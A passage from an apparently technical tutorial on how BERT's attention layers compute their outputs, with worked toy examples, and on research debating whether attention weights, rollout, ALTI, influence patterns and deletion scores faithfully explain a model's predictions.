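aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), summed over all positions m

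For each token i, the weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output for token i is the weighted average of all the values:

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, summed over all positions j

Dividing by √64, or 8, keeps the scores from becoming too large. If the numbers in the queries and keys were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key would have a standard deviation of 8. With scores that large, the softmax would often give nearly all the weight to one token. Small changes to the parameters would then barely change the weights, which would make training difficult.

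Any token can receive information from any other in a single step. In ELMo, information from "vault" would have to pass through every word in between to reach the last "bank", 12 tokens later. However, Vaswani and colleagues note that averaging blurs the values together. Using several heads reduces this problem, since each can take a different average.

### "River" and "bank" by hand

The calculation can be done by hand for a text of two tokens, "river bank", with vectors of two numbers. Let "river" be (0, 3) and "bank" be (1, 1). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose Q, K and V leave every vector unchanged, so each token's query, key and value equal its vector. Since the vectors have two numbers, the scores are divided by √2 instead of √64.

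To update "bank", the head first multiplies matching numbers and adds:

- "bank" with "river": (1 × 0 + 1 × 3) / √2 = 2.12
- "bank" with itself: (1 × 1 + 1 × 1) / √2 = 1.41

The exponentials of these scores are 8.34 and 4.11, which add up to 12.45. So "river" gets a weight of 8.34 / 12.45 = 0.67, and "bank" gets 0.33. The weighted average is

0.67 × (0, 3) + 0.33 × (1, 1) = (0.33, 2.34)

Most of the new information at the position of "bank" comes from "river", but "bank" contributes little to "river". When the head updates "river", the scores are 6.36 for "river" itself and 2.12 for "bank", so "river" keeps 99% of the weight. In a real head, Q and K differ, so the influence in each direction can differ even more.

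### The rest of the layer

The layer puts the outputs of the 12 heads end to end, which gives 12 × 64 = 768 numbers again, and multiplies them by another learned matrix, O. It adds the result to the hidden state that the token had before:

uᵢ = LayerNorm(hᵢ + [zᵢ from head 1, …, zᵢ from head 12]O)

The hᵢ in this formula comes from the skip connection, which adds the token's old vector to the attention sublayer's output. In the example, if O also leaves vectors unchanged, "bank" becomes (1, 1) + (0.33, 2.34) = (1.33, 3.34).

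LayerNorm, or layer normalization, rescales each vector. It subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. (The example stops before this step because, with only two numbers, subtracting the mean and dividing would turn almost any vector into (1, −1) or (−1, 1).)

The feed-forward network then takes in uᵢ and nothing from the other tokens:

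FFN(u) = GELU(uW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, and W₂ reduces them to 768 again. GELU is a non-linear function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. It is a smoother version of the function Vaswani and colleagues used, which sets every negative number to exactly zero. Each of the 3,072 numbers therefore acts a bit like a switch. A second skip connection and normalization complete the layer:

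new hᵢ = LayerNorm(uᵢ + FFN(uᵢ))

This new hidden state is the input to the next layer, which has the same structure but its own parameters. The feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately, but the vector it receives for "bank" already contains information from "river". It can therefore compute something that depends on the two words jointly, like the term for "not" and "bad".

### 109.5 million parameters

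The BERT-base model released by Devlin and colleagues has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens and supports up to 512 positions and two segments. The parameter count follows from these sizes and the formulas above.

| Part of BERT-base | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Token vectors (30,522 × 768) | 23.4 million |
| Position and segment vectors, first normalization | 0.4 million |
| One layer: attention | 2.4 million |
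| One layer: feed-forward network | 4.7 million |
| All 12 layers | 85.1 million |
| Pooling layer | 0.6 million |
| Total | 109.5 million |

The pooling layer applies one more matrix and non-linear function to the final vector of the classification token, for tasks that need one output for the whole text. The total parameter count agrees with the 109.48 million listed in the documentation of Keras, a neural network library. Within each Transformer layer, attention accounts for a third of the parameters and the feed-forward network for the other two thirds, so examining only the attention heads leaves out most of the layer's parameters.

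The bank sentence has 18 different tokens, so it uses only 18 of the 30,522 rows in the token table, but it uses all 85 million parameters in the layers.

The table does not include the attention weights, which the model computes anew as it processes each text. Each head computes one weight for every pair of positions, or 22 × 22 = 484 for the bank sentence. With 12 heads in each of 12 layers, the model computes 69,696 attention weights for that sentence. For a text of 512 tokens, it computes about 38 million.

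### No fixed weight for "bank"

McCormick and Ryan contrast two sentences that use "bank" with different meanings, "The man was accused of robbing a bank" and "The man went fishing by the bank of the river". In a linear classifier that averages fixed word vectors, "bank" contributes w·v/8 to the score of the first sentence and w·v/10 to the score of the second. The contributions differ only because the second sentence has two more words.

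In an attention head, the corresponding coefficient is the attention weight, which the head computes from the words themselves. The table for the toy example shows how much this weight can vary, even though the vector for "bank" is (1, 1) and the head's matrices are the same in every row.

| Text | Weight of "bank" | Weight of the other word | New average for "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "river bank", with "river" as (0, 3) | 0.33 | 0.67 | (0.33, 2.34) |
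| "money bank", with "money" as (1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.33 | (1.00, 0.67) |
| "river bank", with "river" doubled to (0, 6) | 0.06 | 0.94 | (0.06, 5.72) |
| "the river bank", with "the" as (0, 0) | 0.31 | 0.62 | (0.31, 2.17) |

Replacing "river" with "money" doubles the coefficient of "bank". Doubling the vector for "river" nearly triples its contribution to the second number, from 2.0 to 5.7, because its weight grows too. In a linear model, the contribution would only double. In the last row, the vector for "the" is all zeros, so it adds nothing to the average, but it still gets 7% of the weight, which lowers the contributions of both other words.

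One could record the attention weights for a single text and treat them as constants, so that the words' contributions add up exactly, as in a linear model. For "river bank", the second number of the average is 2.34, of which "river" contributes 0.67 × 3 = 2.01 and "bank" contributes 0.33. But if someone deletes "river", "bank" gets all the weight and the second number becomes 1, which is a drop of 1.34 rather than 2.01. In the SQuAD regression, a feature's share of the score equals the effect of removing it, but in an attention head the two can differ, and neither is obviously the right measure of influence.

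The same procedure works for all of BERT. If we also record the standard deviation in each normalization and the factor by which GELU shrinks each number, every step becomes a weighted sum, and the output can be split exactly into contributions from the input vectors and the biases. The resulting coefficients apply only to that text, because changing a word changes almost all of them.

These effects appear even in a very small model. The toy head's only learned numbers are its word vectors, with two numbers per word. So the loss of fixed coefficients comes from how attention combines the numbers, not from how many there are. A model with millions of parameters does give a reader far more to keep track of.

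McCormick and Ryan took the three occurrences of "bank" in their longer sentence and summed each one's hidden states from the last four layers of the real BERT-base. They compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was 0.94 between the "bank" of "bank robber" and that of "bank vault", and 0.69 between the "bank" of "bank robber" and that of "river bank". The fourth of the 768 numbers in each vector was 0.71 for the vault, 0.68 for the robber and −0.93 for the river. If a linear classifier gave this number a positive weight, the number would raise the score for an outcome in the first two cases and lower it in the third.

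This example is only one sentence, and a cosine similarity of 0.69 may make the vectors seem closer than they are. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) reports that BERT's vectors occupy a narrow cone, so even two random words have a fairly high cosine similarity. The survey also reports broader evidence that the vectors of an ambiguous word form clusters corresponding to its senses, and that vectors from later layers depend more on context than those from earlier ones. Not all of this dependence concerns meaning, since one study it covers found that a word's vector also depends on the position of its sentence in the input.

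### 4 × 10²⁸ routes

So far the calculation has covered one layer. To find everything that affects a final vector, one has to go back through all 12. Take a text of 20 tokens and start from the final vector of the classification token. One step back, its information may have come through any of 12 heads from any of 20 positions, or along the skip connection from the same position. That makes 12 × 20 + 1 = 241 choices. Each of them leads to a vector in the layer below, which again has 241 choices. The number of routes from the input to this one vector is therefore

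241¹² ≈ 4 × 10²⁸

About a twentieth of the routes start at any given token, and only one follows skip connections through every layer. The two additional tokens in the bank sentence raise the count to about 10²⁹. This count leaves out the feed-forward networks, which a route can pass through or bypass in each layer. Including that choice multiplies the number by 2¹², or 4,096.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, counted at least 10¹¹ such routes for sentences of a little over ten words. That fits the smaller BERT they used for most of their tests, which has 6 layers of 8 heads each, since (8 × 10 + 1)⁶ is about 3 × 10¹¹. They considered it impractical to list every route even in this smaller model, so they looked for a way to find the most important ones without listing them all.

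The routes matter because any small change to an input word travels along all of them. The derivative of an output with respect to an input measures how much the output changes for a tiny change in that input. By the chain rule of calculus, the effect along a single route is the product of the derivatives of its steps, and the total effect is the sum over all the routes:

derivative = Σ (step 1 × step 2 × … × step 12), summed over all routes

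In BERT, the derivatives for each step form a 768 × 768 table, but single numbers are enough to illustrate the formula. Suppose there are two routes with two steps each, and the derivatives are 0.5 and 0.4 on the first route and 0.6 and −0.3 on the second. Multiplying along each route gives contributions of 0.20 and −0.18, which add up to 0.02. The word has two sizable effects that nearly cancel, so a person who saw only the total might conclude that it hardly matters.

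Software can find the total with little computation by working backward one layer at a time and adding up the routes wherever they meet, without listing each one. This makes derivatives a popular basis for scoring input words, but the total does not show which routes produced it.

The large number of routes is a problem because the factors multiplied along them depend on the text. If attention weights were constant and there were no non-linear functions or normalization, one could multiply the tables of all 12 layers together once and get a single table of coefficients for each pair of positions. That table would be valid for every text of the same length, however many routes it summed over. But as Lu and colleagues point out, attention weights are not fixed parameters of the model, so they have derivatives of their own. A small change to "river" alters both the value it passes on and the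 weight every head gives it.

### ModernBERT and the large generative models

Later encoders keep this basic design. ModernBERT, introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024), is the clearest example of what has changed. It adds improvements from newer models, including many from generative models.

| | BERT-base | ModernBERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 110 million | 149 million |
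| Layers | 12 | 22 |
| Longest text | 512 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Position | Vector added at the input | Rotation of queries and keys |
| Normalization | After each sublayer | Before each sublayer |
| Feed-forward network | GELU | GeGLU |
| Reach of attention | All tokens | All tokens in every third layer, a 128-token window in the others |

To apply the rotation, the model treats each pair of numbers in a query or key as a point on a plane and turns it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0) and the angle is 30 degrees per position. If the tokens are two positions apart, the dot product of the rotated vectors is the cosine of 60 degrees, or 0.5. The result is the same for positions 1 and 3 as for positions 401 and 403, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where they are in the text. *Beyond Sequence Order*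 (2026) notes that this method adds no position term at the input. The first vector for "bank" is therefore the same wherever the word occurs, and position affects the computation only through the attention weights.

Moving the normalization makes one kind of accounting easier. In BERT, each normalization rescales the vector that the skip connection has just carried past a sublayer. In ModernBERT, the sublayer gets a normalized copy and the skip connection carries the original:

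new h = h + Sublayer(LayerNorm(h))

The vector at the end of the last layer is therefore an exact sum of 45 vectors, one from the input and one from each of the 44 sublayers. Researchers can calculate how much each sublayer contributed, but this does not show how much each word contributed, because the output of nearly every sublayer depends on the whole text.

GeGLU adds another source of interactions. It computes two weighted sums of the same input, applies GELU to one and multiplies the result by the other. A product of two sums contains terms like x₁·x₂, which have the same form as the term for "not" and "bad".

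Limiting most layers to a window saves a lot of computing, and Warner and colleagues found that it did not affect performance on tasks in tests on up to 100 billion tokens of training text. For a document of 8,192 tokens, the window reduces the choices per step in those layers from about 98,000 to about 1,500. A sentence of 20 tokens fits inside the window, so it still has all of its routes, about 2.5 × 10⁵² in a model with 22 layers.

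Many of these features are standard in the large models that generate text. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026), a study of a French version of ModernBERT, describes the original ModernBERT as bringing improvements from generative models to masked ones. *Beyond Sequence Order* lists the rotation method, known as rotary positions, among the features ModernBERT shares with many large language models. Both kinds of model also take their basic layer design from the Transformer, including queries, keys and values, the softmax, skip connections and feed-forward networks. BERT-base and OpenAI's first GPT model already had nearly identical designs in 2018.

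The main difference between BERT and generative models was the direction of attention. A generative model has to predict the next token without access to it, so it sets the attention scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of zero. In such a model, the vector for "bank" in "bank robber" cannot depend on "river" later in the sentence. It still depends on the earlier words "stealing", "money" and "vault", to a degree set by attention weights that the model also computes from the text.

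## Attention weights and the paths that bypass them

Attention weights look more like an explanation than any other numbers BERT computes for a text. They are positive, the weights for one position add up to 1, and each weight belongs to a particular token. Software can shade each word by its weight, and the darkest words are often ones a reader would consider important. In a negative film review, the darkest word may be "waste". Some of BERT's attention heads also give a pronoun's largest weight to the name it refers to.

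Such a picture may be plausible (look right to people) without being faithful (matching what the model computes). Three papers from 2019 examined how faithful attention weights are in models simpler than BERT.

### "What a waste of time"

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly tested BiLSTMs. Like ELMo, a BiLSTM reads a text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then computes one weight per word and uses them to average the hidden states, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction.

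Jain and Wallace give the example of a film review that ends with complaints about "a waste of time". The model gave "waste" a large weight and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. When they kept the hidden states but replaced the weights with others that favored the word "was", the prediction was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

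They also checked whether attention ranks words in the same order as two other measures, the derivative of the output with respect to each word and the change in output when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.37 means the rankings agree on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The table shows averages, with a range where the two classes differ.

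| Task | BiLSTM, attention and derivatives | BiLSTM, attention and deletion | No mixing of words, attention and derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles that require two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

Agreement is much better in the last column. That model passes each word's vector through a small network separately, so the vector contains nothing from the other words when it reaches the attention layer. In a BiLSTM, by contrast, the hidden state of "was" may already contain information from "waste", and a weight on "was" does not show which word the information came from.

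Jain and Wallace acknowledge that derivatives and deletion don't necessarily measure a word's true importance either, and that the arbitrary order of many irrelevant words may lower tau. But that noise should also lower the agreement between derivatives and deletion, which still averaged over 0.2 higher than the agreement between attention and deletion.

Finally, they searched for the attention weights that differed most from the model's own while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights placed on entirely different tokens. For many texts, the difference was close to the maximum. The exception was hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes. A few words probably indicate the diagnosis, and moving weight off them changed the output.

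### Erasing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by testing only whether attention weights rank the hidden states by importance, without considering how those states were computed. In trained classifiers with five or ten classes, they set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

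Their main model builds a vector for each sentence and then computes weights over the sentences. On Yahoo Answers, where the task is to identify a question's topic, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the class for 9.2% of texts, while removing a random sentence changed it for 1.8%. So a large weight is some indication of a sentence's influence. But on all four of their datasets, neither removal changed the class for 84% to 90% of texts, even though the average text had only 4 to 16 sentences.

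This could be because several sentences point to the same class, just as the overlapping feature groups in the SQuAD regression compensated for each other. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one after another from the top of the ranking until the class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared attention with a ranking by derivatives, which measure how much a small change to each weight would affect the winning class's probability. For every model that mixed information between words or sentences, the derivative ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Ranking by weight multiplied by derivative often did slightly better than ranking by derivative alone. Grad-SAM similarly combines attention with gradients in BERT.

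In models without mixing, attention did about as well as derivatives, or better. This fits the last column of Jain and Wallace's results. Models that mixed only close neighbors also needed far fewer removals than models that mixed whole texts.

### Attention is not not explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without asking whether any trained model would produce them. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights can be expected to lead to the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that one explanation can be valid even if others exist.

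They first checked whether the models needed attention by giving all words equal weight. The F1 score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics. They dropped the two news tasks because attention weights that a model doesn't need are a poor test of whether such weights explain its output.

Then they trained a whole second model to make the same predictions with different weights. For each text, training minimized

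loss = TVD(new prediction, old prediction) − λ · KL(new weights, old weights)

TVD and KL measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and a larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the weights. They found such models for all four remaining tasks, but for the same change in predictions, the weights usually could not move as far as when Jain and Wallace chose them separately for each text.

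They also used the weights to guide a simple classifier that processes each word without its context. If the weights single out informative words, they should help this classifier too.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
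| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Second BiLSTM, with different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights are clearly not arbitrary, but the test measures which words are useful for the task, which is not quite the same as which words the BiLSTM used. On long reviews, the second BiLSTM itself scored 0.905, slightly above the original's 0.902, even though the divergence between the two models' weights averaged 0.615 out of a possible 0.693. The second BiLSTM therefore performed well with the same weights that worked badly in the simple classifier. Presumably it had learned to carry information from useful words into the hidden states of uninformative ones.

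Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights may or may not explain a model's output, depending on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They say their results should worry anyone who wants the "one true, faithful interpretation".

### From one attention layer to 144 heads

None of the three papers tested a Transformer. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate mostly concerned BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Serrano and Smith warned that models with many heads might behave differently.

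The formula for the weights probably matters little, since Jain and Wallace also tried the scaled dot product that BERT uses and got broadly similar results. The mixing of words matters more, and it is a bigger problem in BERT than in a BiLSTM because, from the second layer on, BERT's heads average vectors that earlier heads have already mixed.

The experiments with alternative weights are harder to apply to BERT-style models. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method failed to produce different weights for question answering and inference. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), alternative weights changed a classifier's predictions more when it had also learned to predict masked words, as BERT does. But Pruthi and colleagues found that people can train models with self-attention (the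 kind BERT uses) to show misleading weights with very little loss of accuracy.

BERT also has 144 sets of attention weights, compared with one in a BiLSTM classifier, and most of BERT's sets are several layers away from the output. Anyone using attention to explain the output has to combine these sets somehow.

### Three tokens, two sets of weights

With Transformers, one can prove that alternative attention weights with the same output exist without searching for them. Suppose a head's value vectors contained only one number each, and a text had three tokens with values 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an average of 2, as do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. One can add any multiple of (1, −2, 1) that leaves no weight negative, and neither the sum of the weights nor the average will change.

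Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved the general case in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. If a text has n tokens and each value vector has d numbers, the weights can move in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without affecting the head's output. In BERT-base d is 64, so a text of 128 tokens has at least 63 such directions and a full text of 512 has at least 447. The softmax makes every weight positive, so a small step in any of these directions normally keeps them all positive. The proof does not apply to short texts such as the 22-token sentence about the bank robber.

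Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that cancels out:

effective attention = A − (projection of A onto the directions that leave the output unchanged)

After this projection, the weights no longer have to add up to 1. In the example, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 become about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43, which still give an output of 2. Effective weights can also be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes another projection, "efficient" attention, which is unique and keeps the weights a probability distribution.

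Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the proof ignores how a head computes its weights. It uses queries and keys of 64 numbers each, which limits the patterns of weights it can produce across a whole text. For each film review in a sample with lengths of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 random alternatives to the head's weights, and the head could not have produced any of them. However, random alternatives may miss the ones a head could produce, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider the weights prone to be non-unique. They built a one-layer Transformer with longer value vectors, whose weights were unique for texts of up to about 380 tokens, and it classified texts about as well as the usual design.

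The objection seems weaker than the phrase "infinitely many attention weights" suggests. BERT computes one particular set of weights, which anyone can read, and the alternatives give the same output only for the exact values in that text. If the second token's value rises from 2 to 3 while the weights stay fixed, the head's actual output is 2.6. The first set of weights gives this result, while the second gives 2.2 and the effective weights give about 2.3. So the original weights are the right ones for predicting what would happen if a value changed, at least within one head.

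### Large weights on short vectors

A more practical problem is that a weight is only half of what a token adds to a head's output. The other half is the vector that the weight multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output for token i as

output = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(hⱼ), where f(hⱼ) = vⱼO

Here O is this head's part of the output matrix. They measure a token's contribution by the length of the whole product, ‖aᵢⱼ f(hⱼ)‖. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5.

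This makes a large difference in BERT. Earlier work had found that many heads give very large weights to the separator token, which has no meaning of its own, and that changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that the separator's vectors tend to be short where its weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary words. A head's weights must add up to 1, but the head can apparently add almost nothing by putting most of that weight on the separator. The separator's peak in the middle layers also disappears with effective attention, which is consistent with this finding.

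Common words showed a similar pattern. A word's frequency had almost no correlation with its attention weight (0.06), but rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75). BERT therefore reduces the influence of words like "the" mostly by giving them shorter vectors, which a picture of attention weights does not show.

### What is left of "bank" after 12 layers

Even a perfect measure for one layer would assign influence to positions rather than to words. Brunner and colleagues estimated how much of each input word remains at its own position. For every hidden state, they computed the derivative with respect to each input vector, then divided that derivative's length by the sum of the lengths for all input vectors. On 408 sentence pairs averaging 58 tokens, a position's own word had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

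An even split among 58 tokens would give each less than 2%, so the original word still contributes clearly more than an even share. It was the largest contributor for about 70% of positions in the last layer, and a linear transformation could recover 93% of the original words from the last hidden states. But a word can be recognizable in a vector that consists mostly of other information. An attention weight on the position of "bank" in layer 11 applies to a mixture, and tracing that mixture back to the input words takes further calculation.

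The simplest method is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020. It averages the weights of each layer's heads into one table A, with a row for each receiving token. It then assumes that half of each new vector comes from the skip connection, and multiplies the tables of all the layers:

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

R = Â₁₂ × Â₁₁ × … × Â₁

I is the table in which every token gets all its information from itself. In the "river bank" example, "bank" gave "river" a weight of 0.67 and itself 0.33, while "river" kept 0.99 for itself. After halving and adding the skip connection, "bank" gets 0.335 from "river" and 0.665 from itself. If a second layer had the same weights, "river" would reach "bank" by two routes:

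0.335 × 0.995 + 0.665 × 0.335 = 0.56

So rollout attributes 56% of the final "bank" to "river". Multiplying the tables covers every route through the averaged attention and the skip connections without listing them, but it assumes that attention and skip connections always matter equally. Like the attention weights, rollout also ignores vector lengths, and because all its numbers are positive, it cannot show one route cancelling another.

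### Replacing the half-and-half assumption

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), a sequel to Kobayashi and colleagues' paper, measures the share of the skip connection instead of assuming it. Once we know the standard deviation σᵢ that the normalization divides by, the output of the attention sublayer is an exact sum of one vector per token, plus a constant. The vector from token j to token i is

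tᵢⱼ = L(Σ aᵢⱼ f(hⱼ)) / σᵢ, summed over the heads

When j = i, the skip connection adds hᵢ inside the brackets. L is the linear part of the normalization, which subtracts the mean and applies the learned factors. The contribution of token j is the length ‖tᵢⱼ‖. By this measure, attention to other tokens has a fairly small effect compared with the skip connection, so rollout's equal split probably overstates the mixing.

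Length doesn't account for direction, though. Suppose the output vector is (3, 1), and three tokens contribute (4, 1), (−3, 0) and (2, 0). The second vector is longer than the third, so it has a larger share of the total length (33% compared with 22%), even though it points away from the output.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, propose a method called ALTI that measures how close each token's vector comes to the output. For the output uᵢ, they compute

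cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖uᵢ‖₁ − ‖uᵢ − tᵢⱼ‖₁), divided by the sum of these values over all tokens

The notation ‖ ‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's numbers. ALTI uses this sum because a few of the numbers in BERT's vectors are very large and would dominate an ordinary length, which squares them. In the example, the output's size is 4 and the distances are 1, 7 and 2, so the three tokens score 3, 0 and 2, or 60%, 0% and 40%. ALTI then multiplies the tables of contributions across layers, as rollout does with attention weights.

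The zero is debatable because removing the second vector would change the output from (3, 1) to (6, 1). That token therefore has a large effect, but ALTI discards it because it works against the result. This may be acceptable for explaining why the output is as it is, but not for finding out what would change it.

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT. They deleted the words each method ranked highest and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. They also tested whether those words alone were enough to keep the prediction. ALTI beat all the gradient methods they tried, by a small margin on short sentences and a larger one on long reviews. This is good evidence that accounting for the skip connections and vectors helps. ALTI still leaves out the feed-forward networks, which can amplify or suppress the information a token has received.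 GlobEnc, another method from 2022, combines the length-based measure with rollout and includes the normalization after the feed-forward network.

ALTI explains a final vector, not a decision. It gives the same word scores whether one asks why a review came out positive or why it did not come out negative. A 2023 extension called ALTI-Logit addresses this for models that generate text. In these models the final vector is a sum of what the sublayers added, so one can multiply each added vector by the output weights U of a candidate word and get its exact share of that word's logit. The method then uses ALTI's table R for the layers below to pass the share back to the input:

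score of input word k = Σ (tᵢⱼ · U) × Rⱼₖ, summed over all layers and positions j

The first factor can be negative, so a word can count against a candidate. Tracing through the lower layers still relies on ALTI's positive shares.

### Looking for the main route

The influence patterns of Lu and colleagues start from derivatives, which include effects that attention weights leave out. They first choose a quantity to explain, such as the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are" at a masked verb. A pattern is a list of points in the network that information passes through, starting at an input word and ending at this quantity. Its influence is

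influence = average of (∂n₂/∂n₁ × ∂n₃/∂n₂ × … )

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the points on the list. Each derivative already adds up all the routes between two points, so a short list covers many routes at once. The average runs over inputs on a straight line from mask vectors to the real text.

The search starts with only the two ends of the pattern. For the first layer, it tries the hidden state of every token as an intermediate point and keeps the one that gives the pattern the most influence, then repeats this for each later layer. In a second pass, it chooses for each step whether the influence goes through the skip connection or one of the heads. For a ten-token sentence in a model with six layers of eight heads, this means comparing about a hundred candidates instead of 3 × 10¹¹ routes. If a word's overall influence is negative, the search looks for the strongest negative pattern.

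Lu and colleagues applied this to a six-layer BERT, looking at how verbs agree with their subjects and how words like "himself" agree with the people they refer to. They also applied it to a fine-tuned BERT-base, using 220 short film reviews as input. Across all tasks, skip connections made up 75.4% of the nodes on the paths found, about three for every attention head. In sentences like "the author that the guard likes is young", information about the subject's number stayed at the subject's position until the last layer, where one head passed it to the verb. Attention weights in the lower layers would not show this, because no head was involved there.

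The patterns can also show words interacting. In "not good", the two words influenced the negative verdict through separate paths. In "not bad", the influence of "bad" passed through the position of "not" inside the network and counted strongly toward a positive verdict, while "not" counted against it.

To test the patterns, Lu and colleagues kept only the hidden states on the paths with positive influence and set all others to zero. They repeated this with the same number of hidden states chosen by other methods. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of the seven tasks.

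| Hidden states kept | "Is" or "are" after a clause | "Himself" or "herself" | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence patterns | 96 | 99 | 97 |
| Conductance (layer by layer) | 93 | 95 | 94 |
| Internal influence (layer by layer) | 66 | 50 | 49 |
| Attention weights | 61 | 65 | 47 |
| All | 96 | 73 | 92 |

Overall, they report that patterns account for information flow 74% more accurately than attention-based methods and 25% more accurately than layer-based ones. The second figure doesn't show how much the two layer-based methods differ. Conductance, one of the two, comes fairly close to the patterns.

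In the last row, the model chose between "himself" and "herself" much more accurately with most of its hidden states set to zero than it did intact. The search had used the correct answer to decide which paths counted as positive, so keeping only those paths removed much of what pushed the model toward mistakes. The high accuracy shows that these paths are enough to produce the right answer, but a faithful account of the model would also reproduce its errors. The attention-based method did not use the correct answer, which makes the 74% look more impressive than it is.

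### What a greedy search can miss

The search never revises a choice, and it scores each point by the total influence of all routes through it. Suppose one hidden state lies on two routes with influences of 0.5 and −0.4, and another lies on two routes with influences of 0.1 each. The totals are 0.1 and 0.2, so the search chooses the second state and returns a route of 0.1, missing the route of 0.5.

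Lu and colleagues concede that the search may not find the best pattern. As a check, they compared the patterns for 100 words with 1,000 random alternatives each, on one agreement task and on the film reviews. Almost none of the alternatives had more influence. This suggests the search does better than chance, but 100,000 samples are few beside 10¹¹ routes. If one route in 100,000 were better, there would be about a million better routes, and the sample could easily contain none of them.

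A bigger limitation is that the search keeps only one point per layer, while BERT may spread information over many. On the agreement tasks, the patterns of hidden states carried roughly 30% of the positive influence. This fell to between 16% and 21% once the search also chose between heads and skip connections. For the film reviews, in the larger model, the figures were 7% and 1%. So even the strongest route the search finds for a word may account for very little of that word's influence.

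The paths also show roughly how well attention weights track influence. When a path went through an attention head, that head had the largest attention weight in 46% to 59% of cases on the agreement and pronoun tasks, compared with 12.5% by chance. On film reviews, the figure was 34%, compared with about 8% by chance. A large weight is therefore evidence of where influence flows, but the head with the largest weight is often not the one on the path, and most steps on these paths do not go through a head.

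## Scoring input words by gradients and by deletion

Deleting a word and running the model again is a more direct test of whether the word mattered than tracing information through 12 layers. Another test, which takes less compute, is to calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in the word's vector. Both methods give each input token an attribution score, a number for how much it contributed to one prediction.

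### Deleting one word from "not good"

Suppose a fine-tuned BERT has one logit for film reviews, and a higher logit means a more positive verdict. These logits are invented:

| Text | Logit |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "good" | +2 |
| "not good" | −2 |

The deletion score of word i in a text x is

score = f(x) − f(x without i)

In "not good", the score of "good" is −2 − (−1) = −1, and the score of "not" is −2 − 2 = −4. They add up to −5, although the logit is only −2. If the words did not interact, "not good" would get −1 + 2 = +1. It gets 3 less than that, so the combination itself is worth −3. With n and g equal to 1 when "not" and "good" are present and 0 otherwise,

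f = −n + 2g − 3ng

Deleting either word removes the whole −3, so the method counts it twice. That makes the score of "good" 2 − 3 = −1.

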